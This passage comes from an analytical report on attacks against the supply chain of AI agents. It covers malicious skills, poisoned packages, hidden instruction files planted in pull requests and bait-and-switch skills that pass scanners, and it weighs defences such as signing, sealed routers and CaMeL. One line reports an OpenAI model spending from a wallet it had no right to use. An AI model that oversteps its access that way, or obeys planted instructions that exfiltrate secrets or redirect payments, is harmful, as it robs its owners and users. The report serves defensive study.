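The clearest attempt to redirect agents' own payments is tiny by comparison. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes bob-p2p, a skill that Straiker found on ClawHub. It supposedly connected agents to a marketplace where they could buy services from one another. Its instructions told an agent to keep its owner's Solana private key in an unencrypted file, buy a token called BOB, and send all payments through servers that the skill's publisher controlled.

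The publisher also posed as an AI agent called BobVonNeumann on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recommended the skill to other agents there. The same publisher released a second skill, for image generation, which Somalkar and Regalado suspect was meant to make the first one look respectable.

The instructions would have redirected an agent that followed them, causing it to make an extra purchase and send its later payments by a different route. Separately, the skill makes key theft easier because any other program on the machine could read the key file, but the published analysis doesn't show the skill sending the key to anyone.

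The evidence linking the token to the servers comes from the public ledger. The wallet that created BOB sent 0.25 SOL to the wallet that the servers used, which also held 4.33 million BOB. The transfer alone is weak evidence, because anyone can send SOL to any address. The link is more plausible because a new wallet's first money usually comes from its owner, and because the recipient held so much of an obscure token.

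Somalkar and Regalado name no victim and give no figure for losses. They put the market value of all BOB tokens at about $2,400, which suggests that very little money went into them. One of the two payment servers was offline, and the other listed no services to buy. *Bob P2P*, the skill's page on the ClawHub market, shows one "current" and one "all-time", which are probably installs, and a figure of 1.7k, which may be downloads. If that reading is right, almost nobody installed the skill.

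That doesn't fit well with Straiker's statement that attackers were already widely exploiting this agent-to-agent route. SecurityWeek also described the attack as active, which was true in that the skill was still available. There is no record of any agent installing it because of a Moltbook post.

The publisher's intent is also a little less certain than the name "scam" suggests. ClawHub flags the skill as suspicious, but one of its scanners gave that verdict with only medium confidence and found that the code matched the marketplace in the description. BOB dates from December 2024, more than a year before Straiker's report. Someone with very poor security habits who was promoting a failed token might have published something similar, with much the same effect on an agent's owner.

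In a post for Straiker, Somalkar and Regalado write that several ClawHub skills posed as wallet managers or trading assistants while changing transaction details, adding referral codes that earned hidden commissions, or sending funds to attackers' wallets. These would be real redirection, and a referral code would be especially easy to overlook because the user's trade still goes through. But the post doesn't identify the skills or list any payments they diverted, so others can't check the claim.

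### A coding agent adds a thief's package

The PromptMink campaign used malicious packages to reach a trading agent through the people and software that built it. Pezo (2026) describes the campaign in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the software security company ReversingLabs. On 28 February 2026, a change to the open-source trading agent openpaw-graveyard added a package for working with the Solana blockchain. The record of the change lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author.

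The Solana package was bait. It contained no malicious code, but its many ordinary dependencies hid a second package that claimed to validate data. The second package searched the machine for configuration files, which often contain passwords and wallet keys, and sent them to the attackers. Later versions also copied whole software projects, and some added the attackers' login key to the machine, so the attackers may still be able to log in after a victim deletes the package.

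Separating the bait from the malicious package made the campaign durable. When npm removed an early version of the malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and changed the bait to depend on it. The bait could keep building a reputation while the malicious package was removed and replaced. A developer who inspected only the bait, and not its dependencies, would have found nothing wrong.

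For the trading agent's users, this is key theft. Whether it also counts as redirection of Claude depends on who chose the package. The co-author line shows that Claude took part in the change, but the developer could have asked for that package by name. In another of Pezo's examples, the agent seems more likely to have chosen the package itself. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook that it had launched a token and that the bait package had a function it needed. This is the bot's own account, though its human owner also commented on it on X.

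Pezo argues that the packages were better at deceiving coding agents than human developers. Two examples can't support that comparison, particularly as nobody counted the humans who installed the packages. He argues more convincingly that an attacker can test a package description on the same model that victims use and revise it until the model recommends the package, but can't practice on a human developer in this way. Liu, Hsu and colleagues did something similar in their experiment with skills.

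Pezo writes that the trading agent ran the malicious code and that leaked credentials gave the attackers access to users' wallets, but he doesn't identify any wallet that they emptied. The trading agent seems to have been an entry for a programming contest, so it may never have managed much money. ReversingLabs found 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months. Those figures reflect the attackers' effort and don't measure how many people they robbed.

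Pezo blames Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. His evidence includes where the attackers hosted their servers, how they laid out the addresses that received stolen files, their interest in blockchain developers and their patience with a single package. He also found overlaps with other campaigns that researchers attribute to North Korea. Another group could imitate most of this, so his conclusion is reasonable but unproven.

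Press reports then gave the group conflicting names. The Hacker News (2026) also calls it Shifty Corsair and connects it to Contagious Interview, a long campaign of fake job interviews. Pezo likewise ties the group to an earlier campaign that used such interviews. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* instead calls it APT37 and Reaper. Security companies normally use those names for a different North Korean group, which one of them calls Ricochet Chollima. The word "Chollima" in both groups' names may have caused the confusion.

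### Instructions left in other people's projects

The Hacker News (2026) describes findings by Socket, a company that monitors software packages, about a campaign known as TrapDoor. The attackers published malicious packages and planted instruction files of the kind that the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code read when they start work on a project. The files contained hidden instructions for the assistant to run a "security scan" that actually searched for secrets and sent them out.

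The attackers tried to get these files into well-known projects by opening pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. Their targets included LangChain, the agent framework used in the tests of stored preferences, and Browser-Use, the web agent that Patlan and colleagues attacked. A pull request does not change the main project until a maintainer accepts it, but the maintainer might first ask a coding assistant to examine it, and the assistant could load the new file as instructions. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether such files could get in through ordinary contributions.

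TrapDoor combines redirection with key theft. The assistant would use its own permission to read files and run commands, and the attackers would receive the secrets. NVIDIA's testers had already shown that Codex would follow an instruction file written by a malicious library. The pull requests show that somebody has tried this kind of attack on real projects, but not that it worked.

Socket found that the attackers behind the TrapDoor packages kept the harmful code on an outside server, so they could change what it did without publishing a new release on PyPI. A developer who had locked a package to one version would still have run the changed code.

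### Gateways and disputed downloads

Attackers have also targeted the software that connects agents to models. In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway library, on PyPI. The code stole credentials from the machines where it ran, which would include any wallet keys stored there. In November, Amazon also reported attacks on model gateways.

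Code inside a gateway could also alter tool calls, as the router in Luo and colleagues' experiments did, but the attacker would have to wait for a payment and recognize it before redirecting it. An attacker can use stolen credentials immediately, or sell them without knowing anything about the victim's business.

Download counts are as hard to interpret for packages as they are for skills. Socket counted 310 downloads of a malicious package connected with the Injective blockchain in July 2026, but Injective said there were none. They may have been counting different things. Package registries also count downloads by automated mirrors and security scanners, which fetch new releases within minutes, so a package can have hundreds of downloads and no users. But one download by a company's build system can put the package into a program that thousands of people run.

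Researchers found a weakness in the agent platform Virtuals Protocol, but their finding is not evidence of an attack. An OpenAI model spent test funds from a wallet it had no right to use, but no attacker was involved, so this was a failure of the agent itself.

### Why nobody has confirmed a redirected payment

| Case | Redirection or key theft | Who or what would do the attacker's work | Confirmed crypto loss |
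|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | Redirection | Human signers | About $1.5 billion |
| Binance | Redirection, after theft of staff credentials | A signing service | About $6.34 billion before freezes |
| bob-p2p | Redirection, with the key left exposed | An agent that follows the skill | None established |
| PromptMink | Key theft | The malicious package | None established |
| TrapDoor | Both | A coding assistant that obeys the file | None established |
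| LiteLLM | Theft of credentials | The malicious library | None established |

Nobody has confirmed, for any of these cases, both that an attacker redirected an AI agent's payment and that the agent's owner lost money. Two of the experiments come close. In one, a thief emptied the researchers' decoy Ethereum wallet, but the thief had copied its key rather than redirected an agent's payment. In the other, an ElizaOS agent paid a stranger, but Patlan and colleagues had set up the agent themselves.

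This may be partly because the ledger alone doesn't reveal such losses, and few people will hire investigators over 100 USDC. Bybit and Binance could afford forensic teams, and the sums were too large to hide.

The attack may also really be rare because thieves would rather have the key. PromptMink offers some evidence for this. The attackers got their code into a program that traded by itself, where they could have tried to alter the trades, but they collected files instead. This preference could change if more operators keep their keys in separate signing services, since the agent would then be the easier way to the money.

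Case reports are particularly poor at showing how often attacks fail. One of the few figures comes from Binance, which, according to The Block, says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. The figure can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Binance did the counting, it can't count attacks it never noticed, and an exchange that holds billions attracts more capable thieves than a firm with 50,000 USDC.

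Most reports of the smaller cases come from security companies such as Straiker, ReversingLabs and Socket. These companies have more reason to announce a new kind of attack than to report that it had no victims, which influences which cases become public.

Public data would allow a better estimate of the losses from bob-p2p. Anyone can add up the payments that reached the publisher's wallets and subtract those that came from the publisher's other addresses. The remainder would be a rough upper limit on what victims paid into those wallets. Determining whether an agent or its owner had decided to pay would require the agent's logs.

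## Tests of defences in the supply chain and in the agent

An agent's logs help only after the money has been stolen. To stop a corrupted component earlier, an operator can examine it before installing it, check the model's answers as they arrive, or check each action before the agent carries it out. Researchers have tested defenses at all three points, and most did well against the attack they were designed for but poorly against attacks that enter somewhere else.

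### Scanning skills and tools before installation

A static check examines a component's files without running them. The simplest kind searches for warning signs, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. This is fast and gives the same result every time. SkillFortify, which compares the signs it finds with the access a skill declares, scanned 540 skills in about 0.3 seconds. But searching for patterns doesn't show whether reading a password file is part of what a skill is meant to do.

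A model-based check uses a language model to judge whether a skill is malicious. Yang and colleagues at Tencent combine this check with a search for warning signs in the skill's files. Their scanner passes the signs it finds to the model as leads, and the model reads the files and compares what the skill does with what it claims to do. The model then labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. The scanner never runs the skill.

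The model that audits a skill is also a target, because the skill can contain instructions to report no problems. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to treat everything in the files as data, and they confine it to the skill's own folder. A skill could still pass the audit by fooling the model, but it couldn't use the model to reach the rest of the machine.

| Scanner | Skills in the test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
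|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | Generated by a program | 92.6% | 0% |
| Tencent's, with Gemini 3.5 Flash | Taken from skill markets | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Tencent's, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Taken from skill markets | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Tencent's, with GPT 5.5 | Taken from skill markets | 99.0% | 18.7% |

In both cases, the scanner's developers also built the benchmark. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills so that they contained nothing suspicious, and he concedes that real ones would be a harder test because they routinely contact the network and run other programs. SkillFortify also traces how data flows from sensitive files to the network, but he reports that this caught no malicious skill that the pattern search had missed.

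Tencent's benchmark contains 5,520 cases, but the published rates fit a test of only about 390 malicious and 166 harmless skills. If that is right, Gemini's 1.2% false alarm rate is based on two false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 4%.

Malicious skills would then make up about 70% of the test, whereas in a real market most skills are harmless. Suppose a share p of the skills in a market is malicious, and a scanner catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then

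share of warnings that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 2% of 10,000 skills were malicious, the share Straiker found on ClawHub, a scanner with Gemini's detection and false-alarm rates would catch 193 of the 200 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 118 harmless ones, so 62% of its warnings would be correct. At GPT 5.5's rates, it would catch 198 but wrongly flag about 1,830, and only 10% of its warnings would be correct. If 0.16% of the skills were malicious, as in the study of 98,380 skills, only about one in nine warnings would be correct even with Gemini. A market operator could pay someone to review 118 false alarms, but a user who mostly sees false alarms will probably start ignoring the warnings.

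For a tool on someone else's MCP server, there may be no code to scan. In that case, Tencent's scanner reads the tool's description, calls the tool with test inputs and checks the responses. This can reveal a poisoned description, but it will probably miss a payment tool that misdirects the money and returns a normal confirmation.

### AIR's field test

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested whether a skill could pass review and change its behavior afterwards (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR built a skill that supposedly designed web pages with a Google tool. AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, which are marks of approval from users. The maintainers accepted it within days, so the skill appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

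The skill's files sent the agent to an outside web page, controlled by AIR, for all setup instructions. At first the page led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, passed the skill. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the page to tell the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

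AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. These claims come from AIR alone, and the company had a reason to make existing markets look unsafe because it was launching its own managed skill market. It counted agents from the addresses the script sent back. If it counted messages instead of distinct users, an agent that ran the script twice would appear twice. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same figure but attributes it to AIR, so it doesn't confirm the count. Its headline is also too broad, because AIR tried only some scanners.

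The method is more credible than the count. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into skills.sh. The company argued that an attacker can keep revising a malicious skill until the scanner accepts it. A better scanner would make that harder, but it wouldn't have helped against AIR's change, because the hostile page didn't exist when the scan ran.

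The detection rates in the table are compatible with AIR's result because they measure how well a scanner judges the files it receives, and AIR changed something outside those files. Bhardwaj says that a skill can escape his analysis by fetching its harmful part later. For the same reason, Anthropic's documentation warns users about skills that fetch content from outside addresses.

An operator can treat a web page of instructions as a dependency. The safest option is to reject skills that need such a page. Alternatively, the operator can save a reviewed copy and block the agent from fetching the live version. Rescanning the page every week would help less, because the page's owner could change it the next day or show the scanner a harmless version.

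AIR's borrowed stars also expose a difficulty with reputation scores. Bhardwaj proposes a trust score for each skill,

T = w₁P + w₂B + w₃C + w₄H

where P measures evidence of the skill's origin, B its behavior under analysis, C its standing in the community and H its past record, and the weights add up to 1. He proves that additional positive evidence never lowers the score. But the theorem applies equally to evidence that an attacker has faked or borrowed. If C included GitHub stars, AIR's skill would have gained trust by joining the collection.

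### Pinning a version

Pinning, or locking a component to one reviewed version, protects an operator only against changes to the component's own files. It would not have stopped AIR, because the skill's files never changed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious entry in a shared registry can spread to every agent that installs skills automatically and affect the agent's behavior in ways a hash check can't reveal.

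Pinning also delays repairs. An operator who had pinned an earlier version of the gateway library LiteLLM in March 2026 would have avoided the malicious releases. But according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, every final release from before 9 August has a flaw that lets any logged-in user make the gateway send its model-provider credentials to a server the user chooses. Operators who pin versions therefore have to keep reviewing new ones, and a small firm may have nobody with the time or skill to do it.

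### Filtering answers from a router

Neither scanning nor pinning protects against a router that changes the model's answer. Liu and colleagues, who tested the 428 routers, also tried three defenses that an operator can add without help from the router or the model's provider.

A policy gate blocks any command that downloads from an unlisted domain or installs an unlisted package. Anomaly screening scores each answer for suspicious features, such as a risky shell command. An append-only log records requests and answers, and its existing entries cannot be changed. The following results are from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which quotes the full paper.

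| Defense | Altered commands | Swapped package names | Attacks that wait for a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

Scripts generated these samples, so the rates don't show how the defenses would perform against live routers. The gate had a perfect score, but an attacker who knew about it got past it every time by hosting the harmful file on a listed domain or placing a script on the machine in advance. The results of anomaly screening depended heavily on how many false alarms the operator would accept. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

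In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, a similar list of domains and packages stopped fewer than half of the malicious calls, and 30% to 44% of the calls it blocked were harmless. The results most likely differ because the studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues' samples fetched files from unlisted domains or installed unlisted packages, which their gate checks for. Many of the malicious calls in the other study did neither. The 100% rate is therefore weak evidence that a list would stop an attacker who can choose a different method.

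Filters that look for strange content can also miss altered answers that look ordinary. Luo and colleagues tested several against their router attack. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best filter caught 30% of the altered programming exercises and 9% of the altered Django patches. The replacement code was valid and plausible, so there was little for a filter to detect. There would be even less to detect in a swapped payment address.

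A gate also has to fail closed, which means it blocks the action if it breaks. In Claude Code, an operator can add a check that runs before each tool call, but if the check crashes or takes too long, the call continues through the normal permission process. An agent that runs without asking its user for approval will then make the call. A mistyped file path can disable the check without warning.

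The log uses only about 1.26 kilobytes per entry and preserves the kind of record investigators need after a suspicious payment. But it contains only what reached the agent, so if it shows a tool call with a thief's address, the firm still can't tell whether the model chose that address or the router inserted it.

### Answers that the provider signs

A signature from the model's provider would settle that question. Luo and colleagues built a system called sign-c, which places one small program beside the agent and another at the provider's end, with the router in between. The program at the provider's end signs

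b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here, s identifies the session, t identifies the turn, q is the agent's request, c is the tool call in the answer, and H computes a hash. The function κ reduces a message to the parts that determine what happens. For an answer, these are the tool calls in order, each with its name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The program beside the agent recomputes b from the messages on its side and forwards the tool call only if the result matches and the signature is valid.

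The function κ is necessary because honest routers reorder fields and change spacing when they convert messages between formats, which would invalidate a signature that covered every character. The signature also covers the session and turn, so a router can't reuse a signed payment later, and the request, so it can't attach a genuine answer to a different question. The agent's side signs its requests too, so the router can't change the prompt unnoticed.

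A router could also remove the signature and report that the provider doesn't sign its answers. The agent's software must therefore be configured in advance to expect this provider's signature, using a verification key from a source the router doesn't control. Checking signatures gives an operator little protection if the checking program comes from the router's own website.

The system rejected every altered answer in the tests. It rejected none of the 694 genuine answers, though the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 0.4%. It added a median delay of 3 milliseconds, while the model took almost 18 seconds to answer. Agents using sign-c completed 80.9% of their AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack or defence. Since sign-c rejected no genuine answers, the difference may come from ordinary variation between runs, or from tasks that stopped after sign-c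 blocked an altered call.

The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not conversion between different providers' formats or answers that arrive in pieces. Luo and colleagues also ran the signing program themselves on their own router. They showed that the method works, but no provider has run it for millions of customers.

A valid signature proves that the provider's end issued this tool call in reply to this request, but not that the call is wise. If the model accepts a forged invoice, the provider will sign a tool call that pays the thief. In the earlier expression T(R(a)), the signature shows that the return path R left the model's choice a unchanged, but that choice may be wrong, and the tool's code T may still alter the payment.

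The signature also does not cover the model's ordinary text. This could matter for ElizaOS, whose wallet plugin asks the model to extract the recipient and amount from recent messages. If the model returns those details as text rather than as a tool call, a router could alter them without invalidating the signature. Luo and colleagues say κ can be extended to such text, but their tests cover structured tool calls.

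Liu and colleagues propose a similar signature that would also cover the model's name, which would help expose a router that replaces an expensive model with a cheap one. They knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and an October 2026 revision of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* says providers still don't offer such signing.

### Routers in sealed hardware

Signing does not stop a router from reading secrets in the agent's requests, although sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router that hides the conversation from its operator. The code that handles requests and answers runs in a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated hardware that Coinbase uses to check wallet policies. Account selection and billing run outside it.

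Before the agent sends anything, a program on its side requests an attestation from the isolated hardware. This signed statement contains a hash of the code running inside. If it matches the hash the operator expects, the agent opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the hardware. The router's owner can see the length and timing of the messages and can refuse to forward them, but can't read or change them.

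The researchers tested AEGIS against the four attacks that Liu and colleagues describe: altered commands, swapped packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked them all and added about 6 milliseconds per request. The code inside the isolated hardware can forward a conversation only to destinations fixed in advance, so the router's owner can't secretly pass it to another reseller.

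The researchers write that attestation proves code identity, "not benignity". Somebody has to read the code and confirm that it does nothing harmful, then build it and check that the hash matches. The researchers kept the sensitive part to 851 lines for this reason. They also planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two coding agents to find them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. This result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the violations, and an attacker would try to write one that such agents overlook.

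AEGIS assumes that the provider, the model and the hardware can be trusted. The router's owner must also be willing to install it. A company that runs a router for its own staff might well do so, but a reseller of cheap or stolen access has little reason to unless customers refuse to use routers without an attestation. Signatures work even through a hostile router, but the model's provider has to adopt them.

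### Separating instructions from data

A genuine answer can still be the wrong one if something in the prompt has misled the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an influential attempt to prevent this through the design of the agent instead of the model's judgment. For the invoice, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One model sees the firm's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice and the order, compares them and makes the payment.
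2. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the amount and the address. This model can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the software applies a fixed policy, such as a rule that the recipient's address must come from the firm's own records.

Hidden text on the invoice can't add a second payment, because the model that writes the steps never reads that text. The text can still make the second model return a false address, which the policy in step 4 has to block. An operator whose policy allows addresses from invoices therefore remains exposed to ordinary invoice fraud.

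Supply chain attacks make it hard to decide what CaMeL should trust. The first model needs information about how the firm handles invoices, which may come from a skill or an instruction file that a stranger wrote. A corrupted file can change the program if CaMeL trusts it, but treating the file as data stops the agent from following it, which defeats the purpose of a skill. Memory poses the same problem, since a stored note might be the accountant's real instruction or one planted by a stranger.

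The separation can also stop an agent from doing useful work. Luo and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell from 87.2% to 37.9% on average, from 81.2% to 56.2% in the simulated bank, and from 80% to zero on the travel tasks. Luo and colleagues developed a competing defense, and they tested CaMeL with only one model. The zero score suggests that their setup may have been incompatible with the travel tasks, so the average could overstate how much CaMeL reduces task completion in practice.

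CaMeL also held the router attack to a 14.5% success rate until the researchers adapted the attack. When the router inserted its own command at the start of the program that CaMeL runs, the success rate rose to 50.1%. CaMeL was designed to stop hostile data and cannot recognize a program altered in transit. A provider's signature could make the alteration detectable if it covered the program.

A firm that pays invoices the same way every time could avoid part of the loss in usefulness by having a developer write the steps once, as ordinary software, and using a language model only to read the documents. The agent then couldn't improvise, but an invoice agent probably doesn't need to, although a trading or shopping agent may.

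### Checking each action against a fixed policy

A policy check in code applies whether or not the model follows it, unlike the warnings in CrAIBench's prompts. Its success depends on how precisely the policy describes what is allowed.

In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, Dang (2026) tested a firewall that models the normal behavior of agents with a regular workflow and blocks departures from it. The firewall removed most opportunities for attack, but where the limits on an action's arguments were loose and unmaintained, attackers evaded it 18% of the time by substituting equivalent wording. Dang concludes that the final protection comes from exact lists of permitted values for the sensitive arguments.

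An exact list of the firm's suppliers' blockchain addresses works well for simple payments, because an attacker cannot get around it by rewording an address. The list helps less when an agent buys services described in plain language, because an attacker can describe a worthless service in acceptable terms.

Permitted actions can also combine into a theft. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack and describes a collection of 153 records of single-step and multi-step attacks. In the firm's case, a hijacked agent might update a supplier's address and then pay that supplier, and a policy that allows both actions would allow the theft. To stop it, the check would have to retain the information that the new address came from an unverified message, or require a person to approve every change of address.

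*AGATE* points out that software placed where an agent calls its tools can inspect a proposed call but may not see what a remote service does afterwards. The firm therefore also needs a check on the finished transaction, such as a wallet provider's recipient list, in case a corrupted plugin changes the payment.

### Missing techniques, unused techniques and unclear duties

It is fair to call the agent supply chain weakly defended, but the weaknesses have different causes.

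| Problem | What exists now | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| A skill's plain-language advice serves the attacker | Scanners that catch many cases but prove nothing | Market operators and users who read the skill |
| A false memory looks true | Comparison with an outside record, where one exists | Developers of agent frameworks |
| Hidden instructions in data | Separation, which can prevent useful work | Developers of agent frameworks |
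| A router alters the answer | Working prototypes | Model providers or router owners |
| A skill's files change after review | Hashes and pinned versions | Market operators and users |
| A payment goes to an unknown address | Recipient lists in existing wallets | Wallet makers and operators |

The first three problems need better techniques. Nobody has a dependable test for whether a sentence in a skill serves the user or an attacker, and a false memory may contain nothing suspicious at all. The other three have usable methods that providers and operators haven't widely adopted. When Bhardwaj surveyed OpenClaw's market in February 2026, it required neither a signature nor a declaration of access, although software registries have used signatures for years. An attacker could still sign a malicious skill, but the signature would tie later versions to the same key.

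In AIR's test, no one had clearly taken on the job of watching the outside page. The maintainers accepted the skill once, the scanner companies checked the files they received, and the people who installed it saw a popular collection and a clean scan. The Hacker News advises users to examine what a skill links to, but AIR aimed its advertisement at marketers and designers, who are among the people least able to do that. A market operator can examine the links once for everyone, and can also withdraw a skill and warn those who have installed it.

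Tool authors can also leave it to operators to limit spending, as elizaOS does when it warns them that its wallet plugin has no spending limits. Circle's default monthly cap protects even customers who have never thought about limits. A cautious default like this is probably more useful than written advice, though it will annoy customers who want to spend more on their first day.

Published guidance covers most of these risks but doesn't specify who must deal with them. OWASP's list for agents helps developers recognize supply chain attacks, but it isn't binding. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers can write requirements into the specification, but they can't make a hostile server follow them. Bhardwaj also cites the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, as covering third-party components.

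Contracts and the general law would have to determine who bears a loss, since these documents don't specify it. If a market approved the skill, a router relayed the answer and the wallet signed a valid transfer, each company could argue that its part worked as described. The firm would probably have to absorb the missing 100 USDC, because proving which component failed would cost far more.
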